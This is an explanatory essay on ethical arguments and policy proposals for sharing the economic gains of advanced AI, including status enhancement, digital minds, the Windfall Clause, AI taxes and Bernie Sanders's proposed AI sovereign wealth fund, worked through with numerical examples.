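McMahan uses numbers to illustrate what a higher status might involve. He supposes that killing one innocent person is permissible if it is the only way to prevent about a thousand others from being wrongfully killed. If the people saved were supra-persons, perhaps 900 would be enough. Killing one supra-person might be justified only if it saved 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people. McMahan concedes that these speculations prove nothing. A difference in status may not be needed to explain the numbers, because he also supposes that supra-persons would live longer and be capable of greater well-being, and so would lose more by dying. For the same reason, a hospital that had to choose whom to save might not treat supra-persons and ordinary people equally, even if they had equal status.

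Douglas thinks that Buchanan's reply fails but that supporters of enhancement have another one. Beings of higher status might make it permissible to harm ordinary people in more circumstances, but the new beings would be better protected, so protection from harm would not necessarily be worse distributed across all beings. *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (Douglas 2012) makes a related argument against Nicholas Agar, who fears that such beings could permissibly use ordinary people in lethal medical experiments. Agar infers from the effect of humans on rhesus monkeys that we would be worse off overall. Douglas objects that humans often treat monkeys wrongly, whereas Agar assumes that the new beings would always act morally, which might require them to compensate us.

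Douglas argues that even without compensation, the value of the new beings' own lives could outweigh the harm. He imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add people to a world that contains only other animals. Adding them would make the animals' lives worse, but would not clearly be wrong. This may be a good defence of creating the new beings, but the bookkeeper would be in the position of the animals and would still be worse off.

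Nobody is close to creating a supra-person. The gains expected from embryo selection are far smaller than the differences that already exist among people of equal status, so Buchanan's reply is sufficient for any enhancement now foreseeable. Wikler's problem could arise much sooner, because a new kind of contract or payment system can exclude people even if nobody has a superhuman mind.

### Enhancement as a condition of belonging

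Critics such as Leon Kass, Michael Sandel and Francis Fukuyama have mostly argued against enhancement itself. Douglas lists the objections Buchanan finds in their work: that enhancement is unnatural, offends against human nature, separates people from their authentic selves, and expresses ingratitude and a wish for mastery. Douglas points out that none of these clearly describes a harm to other people, which makes them weak grounds for a ban in a liberal society.

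They are much better grounds for an exemption. Someone who asks to be left alone needs only a serious belief that others can respect without sharing, not proof that enhancement is wrong for everyone. Countries excuse pacifists from military service on the same basis. Many Christians, for example, believe that God made every person in his image, so human worth is a gift and does not increase with intelligence. They could tolerate neighbours with implants and still object to a society that required an implant for full membership.

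Jürgen Habermas offers a secular objection to enhancing a child's genes before birth. Pugh (2014), in *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom*, finds two arguments for it in Habermas's work. One concerns the child's freedom from interference by others. The other concerns what Habermas, following Hannah Arendt, calls natality, the idea that a person can see her life as her own only if nobody else designed its beginning. Pugh thinks liberal critics have often misunderstood these arguments, though he also suggests ways to answer them. If Habermas is right, a society that required genetic enhancement for full membership would damage the autonomy it was supposed to respect.

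Supporters of enhancement reply that people have always improved their abilities, for example through writing and schools. Under Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's "reversal test", people who think both more and less intelligence would be bad need to explain why the present amount is best. If they can't, they may simply be attached to the way things are. Cherry and Fan (2026), in *Human Enhancement, Bioethics, and Moral Diversity*, report that some supporters go further and argue that enhancement may be morally required, because nature distributes talents unequally and technology could even them out.

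None of these replies justifies excluding people who refuse enhancement. The reversal test concerns whether greater intelligence would be good, and the architect could agree that it would and still decline to alter her brain. Making opportunities more equal is a reason to offer enhancement to people who want it. Hughes would base citizenship on being a person, whether or not that person is human or enhanced, so his own principle protects anyone who refuses. Transhumanists and their critics could therefore agree that unenhanced people should keep every legal right, but still disagree about whether others should bear any of the burden of their refusal.

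Societies already face that disagreement over schooling, which is compulsory partly because people need it to earn a living. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade for religious reasons. Justice William Douglas objected that the Court should have considered what the children wanted. The architect's daughter would have the same complaint, and if the enhancement had to happen before birth, nobody could have asked her.

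## Arguments for giving everyone a stake, and objections to them

A guaranteed stake would let people refuse enhancement and support those whom enhancement doesn't help. But the owners of the machines may reasonably ask why they should pay for it, and an appeal to equality will persuade only those who already value equality.

Bostrom and colleagues therefore leave open how equal a society should be, and look for special circumstances in a transition to superintelligence that should make people more willing to share than they are now, whatever their politics. They call this a "vector field" approach, after the diagrams in which an arrow at each point shows which way to move. Three of the circumstances favour wide sharing: the transition would endanger everyone, nobody knows who will profit from it, and the profits could be enormous.

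### Payment for bearing a risk

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the argument from danger with the girl in Azerbaijan. Creating superintelligence carries some risk of destroying humanity, and fairness requires that everyone exposed to that risk get a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well. Universal benefit therefore covers everyone alive at the transition and anyone else it could harm.

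But people normally owe compensation only for harm they cause. A driver who speeds past a pedestrian and misses her may be fined, but he doesn't owe her compensation. If superintelligence arrives safely, the girl in Azerbaijan seems to be in the pedestrian's position.

People who put others at risk usually owe compensation only if they cause harm. This rule works for drivers because a driver who hits somebody can pay afterwards. After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive the money, so the developers of a technology that might kill everyone would never pay for the risk they imposed. Bostrom and colleagues therefore propose a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers would consider payment for the risk itself, especially where the victims would be dead or the people responsible could not afford to pay.

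A payment commensurate with the risk is hard to determine. Suppose the bookkeeper in Ohio would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death for $1,000, and would want proportionally more for larger risks. She would then want $100,000 for a 1% chance. The bookkeeper in Malawi is much poorer and might accept the smaller risk for $20, so the same method would give her only $2,000 for the same 1% risk. Paying both the same amount would avoid this disparity, but it would need some justification besides what each person would have accepted.

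Bostrom and colleagues also warn that charging innovators for the dangers they create, without crediting them for the benefits they bring to others, could discourage useful experiments. Someone whose illness AI has cured may already have received part of her compensation. And a firm doesn't normally owe anything to people it outcompetes, so under this argument the bookkeeper in Ohio has a claim for the risk to her life but not for the loss of her job.

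### Insurance before anyone knows the winner

Nobody can be sure who will create advanced AI, or when or where. Extra money matters less to people the more they have, so most would rather have a moderate income for certain than a small chance of a fortune. Bostrom and colleagues infer that nearly everyone would benefit from an insurance-like scheme that redistributed some of the gains. They compare the situation to Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing what place they will have in it.

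Suppose one of ten people will end up with 1,000 and the others with 10 each, and the value of money to each is its square root, as in the earlier example of prioritarianism. If they all have the same chance of getting the 1,000, each has an expected value of about 6.0. If they agree beforehand to share everything equally, each gets 109, which has a value of about 10.4, so all ten should accept such an agreement.

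Insurance is less attractive to anyone who expects to win. A person who thinks she has a 40% chance of winning has an expected value of about 14.5 without an agreement, so she would refuse to share everything. She should still sign a weaker agreement in which the winner splits a tenth of the 1,000 among the other nine, because that would raise her expected value to about 14.8. Someone who was 90% sure of winning would refuse even the weaker agreement.

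Bostrom and colleagues give reasons to doubt such confidence. Investors can't buy shares in a start-up they don't know exists, and by the time a new kind of asset is obviously valuable, much of the growth may be over. Even a rich, well-diversified investor could fall behind someone who made one huge, lucky bet. These are good reasons for most rich people to want insurance, but they will persuade fewer as the likely winners become clearer.

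A worse problem is that the argument gives self-interested people no reason to include those who have no chance of winning. Suppose an eleventh person, who is certain to end up with 10, asks to join the agreement to share everything. Each member would then receive 100 instead of 109 and get nothing in return. The bookkeeper in Malawi is in much the same position. Self-interested people would leave her out, just as they would under justice as self-interested reciprocity.

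Rawls avoids this result because the people behind his veil don't know whether they are the woman in Malawi. But the veil is imaginary, and the owners of an AI company know their actual position. To include her, the argument has to rest on fairness, and the owners can then accept that sharing is in most people's interest but deny that it is in their own.

### Keeping the transition orderly

Insurance is useless if the agreement collapses before anyone can claim. Bostrom and colleagues therefore want continuity, meaning a transition orderly enough for existing agreements and safety nets to survive, without unnecessarily large shifts in wealth and power. They distinguish concentration, in which fewer people own or control more, from permutation, in which people change places, so that someone's present wealth is a poor predictor of their future wealth.

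They think advanced AI makes extreme versions of both more likely. Income from capital is less evenly spread than wages, so inequality would tend to grow as machines replaced workers. The first developer of superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage. Automated policing could also let a regime survive without support from the public or the wider elite, so it could keep more of the country's output for itself.

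Continuity is most useful to people with something to lose. It would protect the architect's investments, but the bookkeeper in Malawi might do better if everyone's place in the economy were reassigned at random. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that random reassignment would benefit poor people on average. They answer that people who favour redistribution for unselfish reasons usually want less inequality, not a few poor people trading places with the rich. That seems right, but it gives the bookkeeper little reason to want continuity unless universal benefit comes with it.

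### When generosity costs almost nothing

The argument from abundance is that many aims take only a limited amount of money to satisfy, so if the economy grew enormously, a tiny fraction of it could pay for all of them. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that the priority in a very rich world would be to make sure that generosity did not fall to zero. They call this epsilon-magnanimity, after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small positive number. It covers a wide range of aims that would take a minute fraction of resources and that few people oppose except because of the cost. Basic incomes, art, community projects and help for animals could all qualify.

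One example is a planner who cares a lot about cheap meat and slightly about animals. She allows factory farming while the economy is poor, but discourages it once the economy is rich enough that the extra cost of meat no longer matters much. A planner who doesn't care about animals at all never discourages it, however rich the economy becomes.

Their example of 5% of world output paying everyone $40,000 a year uses population for 2018 but output for 2017. The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) gives projections of output for 2026, at market exchange rates and adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) reports a United Nations projection of 8.3 billion people for July 2026, while the Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion. The table uses the larger figure.

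| | Original calculation | With figures for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 7.6 billion | 8.3 billion |
| Cost of $40,000 each | $304 trillion | $332 trillion |
| Output at which that cost is 5% | $6,080 trillion | $6,640 trillion |
| Actual output at market exchange rates | $81 trillion | $126 trillion |
| Required growth at market exchange rates | 75 times | 53 times |
| Actual output adjusted for local prices | $128 trillion | $223 trillion |
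| Required growth adjusted for local prices | 48 times | 30 times |

Much of the world's apparent progress toward the target is inflation. If $40,000 in 2018 bought as much as $52,000 does now, the economy would have to grow 39 to 68 times to reach it. The IMF's growth rates imply that world output will have risen by about 26% after inflation between 2018 and 2026, but only about 16% per person, because there will be 9% more people.

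Even without an adjustment for inflation, an economy would take 115 to 134 years to reach the target at 3% annual growth, compared with 13 to 15 years at 30%. So the example depends on AI raising growth far above its usual rate.

People may fail to be generous even when generosity is cheap. At market exchange rates, 5% of world output would already be enough to pay every person about $760 a year, yet no group of governments does this. The money would hardly change the life of the bookkeeper in Ohio, but it would make a large difference to many people in Malawi.

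Bostrom and colleagues can reply that a basic income today would be less generous, require more redistribution and perhaps cause many people to stop working. Losing those workers would matter much less if machines did nearly all the work. They also suggest that powerful people who are unsure what they owe others could satisfy many possible obligations at almost no cost. An owner who thought there was a 10% chance that he owed everyone a living might well give up 1% of his wealth to be safe.

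These replies make generosity more likely but don't guarantee it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest two ways to keep it from falling to zero. Many people with different values could keep some influence over the future, or, if one person or group became extremely powerful, others could try to ensure that this person or group was at least slightly generous. Spreading influence seems safer because it doesn't depend on one party's character.

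Epsilon-magnanimity also leaves a gap because it covers only aims that few people oppose for reasons other than cost. Suppose the bookkeeper in Ohio refuses a free enhancement that would let her earn a living. Her neighbours might object on principle to supporting her, even if it cost them a cent a year. Epsilon-magnanimity would then not cover her income, and the case for supporting her would have to rest on one of the other arguments.

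### A floor, a share or a say

The argument from danger supports different claims depending on how one sees the people in danger. If they are like bystanders, they have a claim to a sum that reflects the size of the risk, however rich the developers become. If they are more like investors who were forced to stake their lives on the project, they have a claim to part of the profits. Bostrom and colleagues write of a portion of the benefits, which suggests a share, but their reasoning doesn't show that the share must be large.

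Insurance could take the form of equal shares or a floor. The ten people in the example would choose equal shares because the square root keeps rising, so extra money always has some value to them. If money had almost no value above a comfortable income, they would do nearly as well with a floor. Insurance is also the most direct of the three arguments for spreading power, since people who would rather control their own lives than gamble for control over others have reason to guarantee one another basic rights.

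The argument from abundance supports a guaranteed minimum for everyone, but it gives no reason to pay people more once they have enough for the aims it covers. It supports distributing power widely only as a way to ensure that some generosity remains.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively suggest three minimum levels, and think the case for each is weaker than for the one before. The first is that everybody should have access to at least "a fantastically good life". The second is that everybody should have at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe. The third is that present-day humanity should control a significant fraction of all resources, such as 10%, widely distributed.

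The only minimum for each person is a fantastically good life. Giving each of 8.3 billion people a quadrillionth of the total would take less than a thousandth of 1% of it. But Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate of 10^18 to 10^20 reachable stars, so each person's quadrillionth would equal 1,000 to 100,000 stars. If people divided the 10% equally, each would get about 12,000 times that amount. Bostrom and Shulman think sharing on this scale is compatible with large private returns for AI companies and their investors.

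None of these arguments requires the recipient to take part in the economy. The girl in Azerbaijan bears the risk whether or not she ever works, insurance pays people for their losses, and a generous owner can support someone who does nothing in return. The arguments therefore don't show that anyone should have a role in the economy. A very rich society could keep some roles open with a small share of its wealth, but this would preserve participation only if a role that depends on other people's generosity still counts as participation.

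### Foreigners and future people

An AI catastrophe would harm people across borders, so if being put at risk entitles people to a stake, a bookkeeper abroad has the same kind of claim as one in Ohio. A fund for "every citizen", like the one OpenAI proposed, would include only the bookkeeper in Ohio. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a state so rich that 0.1% of its output could give everyone in the world an excellent life. If that cost $40,000 a year for each of 8.3 billion people, the state's economy would have to be about 2,600 times the size of today's world economy.

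Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that states now favour their own citizens even when foreigners are poorer and would benefit more. Defenders of this practice often argue that we owe more to members of our own communities than to strangers. Shulman and Bostrom reply that AI assistants and colleagues might become closer members of a community than people on the other side of the world. If those AI systems had interests of their own, the same argument could justify favouring them over a bookkeeper in Malawi.

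It is less clear how universal benefit applies to people born after the transition. They could not have been in danger before they existed, and they can't buy insurance. On a strict "person-affecting" view, people have duties only to those who already exist. Shulman and Bostrom note that on this view nobody would have a reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and they expect most people to reject the view because of this.

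The form of the stake affects people born later. If everyone alive at the transition received a permanent block of shares, a child born afterward would depend on an inheritance, and one of six siblings might receive a sixth as much as an only child. A guaranteed minimum for each new person would avoid that inequality, but its total cost would grow with the population. Bostrom and Shulman think it very plausible that the dead should also get some consideration, such as more than 1% of humanity's allocation, perhaps by having their wishes carried out.

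### Minds that anyone can copy

"Everyone" might include digital minds, which would be computer systems whose own interests mattered morally, such as emulated brains or some future AI systems. Shulman and Bostrom assume that suitably designed machines could be conscious. They defend the principle that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whether they run on cells or silicon. If that principle is right, it would be hard to justify excluding digital minds just because they are machines. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that people may owe some early AI systems compensation for the restrictions that safety required, and that developers could preserve copies of these systems and compensate them later.

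Equal payments would soon become unworkable if anyone could create new recipients at will. Sharing $332 trillion a year among 8.3 billion people would give each person $40,000. If a million digital minds also became eligible and their number doubled every week, they would be about as numerous as humans after 13 weeks, and the payment would have halved. After 23 weeks it would be about $40 a year, which might be enough for a digital mind to live on but not for a human.

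Shulman and Bostrom also argue that some digital minds might get far more well-being than any human from the same resources. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that they confuse this with the claim that digital minds could outweigh humans by outnumbering them. The distinction matters, but the payments would collapse even if no digital mind had a stronger claim than a human.

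They suggest limiting copying. A creator might have to post a bond that covers the new mind's needs, or obtain one of a fixed number of permits. Bostrom and colleagues would also allow some new minds without an endowment, as long as the population grew no faster than the economy. Shulman and Bostrom test whether such rules discriminate against machines by asking what we would do if people could make a baby from garden waste every few minutes. Societies would presumably limit that too, or their welfare systems would soon go bankrupt.

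Copying would undermine equal votes in a similar way. In a country with 200 million voters, a party could win every election by creating 201 million loyal supporters. Bostrom and colleagues see three options. A society can deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new voters, or let political power go to whoever can afford the most copies.

One version of unequal voting would make creators share their votes with the minds they create, so that copying brought no political advantage. Bostrom and colleagues would apply the same rule to biological children. But if a couple with four children divided two votes among six people, each would have a third of a vote, while their childless neighbours kept one each. Bostrom and colleagues also mention Hanson's idea of giving more votes to minds that run faster, which would stop people from gaining influence with many slow, cheap copies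 but would favour those who could afford fast computers. Restricting the creation of voters seems the least unfair of these options, though governments would have to know what was running on privately owned computers.

Counting recipients assumes it is clear where one mind ends and another begins. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticizes Bostrom and Shulman's list as "too anthropomorphic", and argues that it adapts the spirit of human rights to a world where the concepts behind those rights may not survive. Two identical copies of a bookkeeper might be two people with two claims, or one person running twice. A rule for dividing a stake would have to settle which. Splitting the original's payment between the copies would at least remove the incentive to make copies for money.

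Shulman and Bostrom think humans and digital minds could both do very well if humans received 0.01% of resources and digital minds received the rest. In a sufficiently rich world, they suggest, most people might find that share at least 90% as good as having everything. Whether such a small share would be enough depends heavily on how rich the world has become. For 0.01% of output to pay 8.3 billion people $40,000 a year each, the economy would have to be about 26,000 times its present size. If it were only 53 times its present size, the same share would pay each person $80 a year.

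## Proposals for sharing the gains from AI

These arguments benefit people only once someone turns them into a contract, a law or a shareholding. The main proposals rely on promises by AI companies, taxes that pay for cash transfers, public funds that own shares, or letting anyone in the world buy shares. They differ in what people would get, who would be covered, when the claim begins, who could cancel it, and whether it brings any say over AI. The two bookkeepers and the architect would fare quite differently under each.

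### A promise to give away enormous profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies sign a binding contract to give away part of their profits if those profits ever exceeded any in history. The amount owed would depend on a company's yearly pre-tax profit as a percentage of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. A percentage works better than a fixed dollar threshold because AI might make the economy so large that a trillion-dollar profit was ordinary. The table shows the paper's illustrative rates and the sums they would imply at the 2026 output of $126 trillion.

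| Profit as a percentage of world output | Profit in 2026 dollars | Part of the profit in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $126 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $126 billion to $1.26 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.26 trillion to $12.6 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12.6 trillion | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its band, so a company always keeps more by earning more. In the proposal's worked example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It gives away nothing from the first $268 billion, $24.12 billion from the next $2,412 billion, and $464 billion from the remaining $2,320 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of the profit.

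Divided equally among today's 8.3 billion people, that would be $59 each per year, which would be useful in Malawi but barely noticeable in Ohio. Payments under the clause could be much larger in a much larger economy. In the earlier example, giving everyone $40,000 cost 5% of world output. A single company would owe that 5% if its profits reached about 16% of world output.

The brackets make the payment depend heavily on how many companies share the profits. One company with profits of 2% of world output would give away 0.209% of world output. Two companies with 1% each would give away 0.018% between them, less than a tenth as much, although they might have put just as many people out of work. Applying the brackets to the industry's combined profits would solve this problem, but the companies would then have to agree on how much each should pay.

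In 2018, only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, earned enough to leave the lowest bracket. Apple's profits were about 0.06% of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues included the 1% band so that companies would get used to paying before large sums were due. Early payments would also help persuade a court that a company had meant to be bound.

A company needs some reason to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues think that signing could attract employees who care about the social effects of their work, and could make governments less likely to tax the company heavily or seize it. These benefits would start immediately, while the cost would be distant and unlikely. They imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 onwards. Discounting future costs at 10% a year, they value its promise at $649 million, about 1.6 times what the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.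 (They multiply by 0.9 for each year of delay. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.08 billion.)

That figure rises steeply as a windfall becomes nearer and more likely. If a company had a 10% chance of owing the same amount every year starting ten years from now, its promise would cost about $207 billion by the usual method. O'Keefe and colleagues foresaw this and urged companies to sign early. Delay would also weaken their legal argument. They think directors of a company registered in Delaware, as many large American ones are, could lawfully sign because the expected cost is low and the benefits to the company could be significant. Directors would find it much harder to make that case for a promise costing $207 billion. The companies most likely to earn a windfall therefore have the most to lose by signing.

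O'Keefe and colleagues also discuss how a company might try to escape the clause after signing it. It could move profits to a subsidiary, so they would count subsidiaries' profits too. It could sell its AI to a company that hadn't signed, but the sale price would count as profit. They do not claim to have closed every loophole, and they are not very confident that companies should adopt the clause.

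O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who would receive the money. A worldwide scheme seems to them a sensible default, but they ask whether the money should be divided equally among countries or among people, and whether poorer countries should get more or get it sooner. Recipients might elect some of the people in charge or have a right to challenge them in court. They also consider giving the companies some influence over the spending to encourage them to sign.

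When people have no say over money meant for them, it can fail to reach them. O'Keefe and colleagues mention Union Minière, a company that made huge profits from uranium in the Belgian Congo. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque to support social welfare there. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

The bookkeeper in Malawi would clearly benefit from a worldwide scheme. The bookkeeper in Ohio might also qualify, but she could lose her job many years before any company earned a windfall, and it's possible that none ever would. The architect would probably help to pay, since the money would come from profits that belong to shareholders like her.

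### Taxes that pay for cash transfers

Governments can tax companies that would never sign a windfall clause. In their September 2026 survey, Growiec and colleagues compare taxes that could pay for a basic income. They expect some of these taxes to remain much more effective than others as AI improves.

This is because, in their model, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computers, robots and other equipment. AI software can be copied onto every available machine, so the supply of machines limits production. Software stops being scarce, and its share of income shrinks towards zero.

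This weakens the case for a "token tax" on the use of AI models. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, and companies commonly charge for AI by the token. Suppose an economy produces 1,000, of which 200 goes to the owners of AI software and 300 to the owners of equipment. A 20% tax on software income raises 40, or 4% of output. Years later, it produces 10,000, with 100 going to software and 9,800 to equipment. The same tax now raises 20, or 0.2% of output, while a 20% tax on equipment income would raise 1,960.

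Growiec and colleagues think that a token tax could at first reduce inequality more than a tax on capital, since so few people own AI companies. They expect this effect to fade, assuming that each input earns roughly what it contributes to production. But if one company had the only model that could do some essential job, it might keep charging a high price, and a token tax would continue to raise money.

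Taxes on land and energy have practical advantages. Owners cannot move land abroad, and taxing it does not reduce its supply. Governments can measure electricity use with existing meters. But Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that less than 5% of income now goes to owners of natural resources. If that is true worldwide, even a tax that took all of this income would raise less than about $760 a year for each person in the world.

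Growiec and colleagues take another proposal from *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026). Countries would agree to cap the production of robots and computing power, auction permits to make them, and pay the proceeds to everyone as a "Citizen's Dividend". This would have much the same effect as a capital tax that funds a basic income, but it would be harder to evade because companies would have to buy permits before they had any profits to hide.

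Anton Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing consumption in the years before full automation, according to Growiec and colleagues' summary of *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026). They argue that taxes on wages will do less to reduce inequality as labour's share of income falls. A constant tax on consumption could play the main role during the transition, and it doesn't discourage investment as a capital tax can.

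Consumption taxes usually take a larger fraction of income from poor people, who spend most of what they earn. Equal cash payments can more than offset this. Suppose one person earns $20,000 and spends it all, while another earns $1 million and spends $200,000. A 10% tax on spending takes $2,000 from the first and $20,000 from the second. If the government divides the $22,000 equally between them, the first person gains $9,000 overall, even though the tax took 10% of her income and only 2% of the other person's.

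A consumption tax would raise too little revenue if AI used most of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption, such as building more machines. If people consumed only 1% of output, a 10% tax on their spending would raise just 0.1% of output. Korinek and Lockwood conclude that governments would then need to tax capital directly.

Capital taxes have a different weakness. A few people still own the capital, and they can move it abroad, misreport its value, or lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than their profits. Growiec and colleagues therefore see advantages in universal basic capital, which would make everybody an owner. They add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate their holdings. Otherwise, the bookkeeper in Ohio might have to sell hers to pay for a car repair, and richer people would end up owning the capital again. The rule would protect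 her long-term income, but she couldn't draw on her holdings in an emergency.

A legislature can create any of these taxes, and a later one can repeal it. People who receive the money have a say over AI only through their votes. Wealthy opponents can also spend heavily to stop a tax from passing. California's Proposition 40 would have imposed a 5% tax on the wealth of billionaires who lived in the state at the start of 2026, to pay for health care, food assistance and education. *Dems Put Wealth Taxes on the Agenda* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) describes a $300 million campaign against it, including $100 million from the Google co-founder Sergey Brin. On 5 November, with 60% of ballots counted, the proposition had 45% support and seemed certain to fail.

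The bookkeeper in Ohio could do well from taxes and transfers if Congress passed them. Under a capital tax, the architect would pay more than she received, but she would pay little under a consumption tax if she lived modestly and reinvested her gains.

The bookkeeper in Malawi would depend on a government with few AI companies to tax. The survey includes a proposal by an economist called Garman to base what companies pay into a universal-capital fund on their domestic sales, so that they gain nothing by moving abroad. Malawi could use the same method to charge foreign companies that sold AI there. This could help her a little, but it would not raise much because Malawians can't afford to buy much AI, and the companies might pass the cost on to them.

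### Public funds that own shares

A public wealth fund can give citizens a share of profits without giving them stock they can sell. OpenAI proposed one in a paper on 6 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The Decoder reports that OpenAI did not specify how the government would finance the fund. A critic in Tech Policy Press called the whole paper a "policymercial", meaning marketing in the form of policy.

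A more specific proposal emerged in July, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to an American public fund (cited in Moon, 2026).

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in June 2026. It would give the public half of each company it covers through a one-time tax that AI companies pay in newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the Treasury, so an investor who had owned 10% of the company would then own 5%. If the company later issued 20 shares to its staff, it would have to issue another 20 to the fund.

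The bill covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics or large AI models. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* points out that this would probably include many companies besides the industry's leaders. A company with AI revenue of $199 million would give up nothing, while one with $201 million would give up half its shares, so a growing company would have a strong reason to stay just below the threshold. The Windfall Clause avoids such a jump by using brackets.

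Companies that also do other business would have to split off their AI operations, so that the public would own half of only those operations. Sanders argues that the public has a claim to them because companies built AI from books, songs, code and conversations that millions of people created.

According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), the fund would be worth $7 trillion at June 2026 share prices. Paying out 5% a year could give every American more than $1,000. The table compares Sanders's proposal with the smaller stake of 5% that Altman suggested. The second row applies Altman's stake to all the companies in Sanders's estimate, and the third applies it only to OpenAI, which *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) valued at $850 billion.

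| Public holding | Value | Payout at 5% a year | For each American | For each person in the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of large AI companies | $7 trillion | $350 billion | About $1,000 | $42 |
| 5% of the same companies | $700 billion | $35 billion | About $100 | $4 |
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.5 billion | $2.1 billion | About $6 | 26 cents |

Even the largest payment would not replace the Ohio bookkeeper's wages. Sanders's fund could pay each American $40,000 a year only if the companies' combined value rose from $14 trillion to about $560 trillion.

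The first cheques might also be much smaller than $1,000. The bill authorizes Congress to spend 5% of the fund's market value each year, less running costs, but Congress would have to vote for the money and could spend it on health care, education or housing instead of cash payments. Under the bill, no payout could require the fund to sell shares. If the companies paid dividends of 0.5% of their market value, the fund would receive $35 billion a year, enough for about $100 per American. The rest of the $1,000 would have to come from voluntary share sales or elsewhere in the budget. In July, Fortune (2026) likewise asked how the government would earn income from AI companies, which are growing quickly and need a lot of cash.

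### Objections to public ownership

Another objection to Sanders's plan, and the main worry in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (Kimball, 2026), is that a government with so much invested in AI companies would never let them fail. The bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing company, but this only partly answers the objection. Congress could rescue one with other money, and would be under pressure to do so if voters' dividends were at risk.

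Analysts told The Center Square that the tax would drive AI companies overseas and put those that stayed at a disadvantage. According to Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would still apply to a company that moved abroad if people in the United States still managed it or most of its shareholders stayed the same. These rules would not stop someone from founding a new company in another country. They also don't address the concern that entrepreneurs may put less effort into companies they expect to lose half of.

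Share prices could also fall. The senator's office replies that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses. The government would not have paid for the shares, but people who relied on the dividend would still lose income. If the fund lost half its value, a payment of $1,000 would fall to $500. Alaska has paid its residents an annual dividend from its oil fund for decades, and according to the bill, that dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023.

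Fortune adds that owning shares in AI companies would not necessarily make those companies pay for the disruption they cause. The bookkeeper in Ohio would receive the same dividend as the architect or someone whose job was safe. A dividend is therefore a poor substitute for unemployment insurance, although a government could offer both.

Sanders's fund would also give the public a say in how companies are run. Seven commissioners would vote its shares and choose as many company directors as its holding allowed. The president would nominate the commissioners from congressional leaders' lists, subject to Senate confirmation, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. They would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial soundness. The directors they chose could put these goals ahead of profit,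 and other shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

Such directors could, for instance, oppose a product that would put thousands of bookkeepers out of work. The fund could therefore protect people's place in the economy as well as pay them. But saving those jobs might mean a smaller dividend for everyone. American Action Forum thinks that giving the government a role on company boards would create perverse incentives. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that critics of public shareholdings overlook their benefits for civic life.

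A 5% holding would threaten the companies less, and might even protect them. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may want public investment as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. If every voter received a dividend from OpenAI, a politician who proposed strict limits on the company could expect voters to object. That would be a problem for safety, and a bigger one with a 50% holding, unless the commissioners were willing to accept lower profits.

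### The politics of a public stake

A public stake has support in both American parties. President Trump has already taken government stakes in Intel and IBM, and in June he planned to meet AI companies to discuss giving the public equity in them. Stan noted that there was no legal mechanism for this. The same month, Fortune (2026) cited reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use shares in AI companies to fund Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children.

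The bill's findings name OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as industry leaders who back an AI wealth fund, but that does not mean they support a 50% public stake. Altman's reported offer is a tenth of what Sanders wants, and the Musk proposal that the bill quotes is for federal cheques, with no mention of a fund. Sanders told Fortune in June that the bill had no official cosponsors.

The bill's last action was its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on 18 June, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats have since won a large majority in the House, and Rosenberg and Rainey report continuing interest in wealth taxes within the party. But bills lapse at the end of each Congress, so Sanders will have to reintroduce his in January 2027 if it doesn't pass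 before then.

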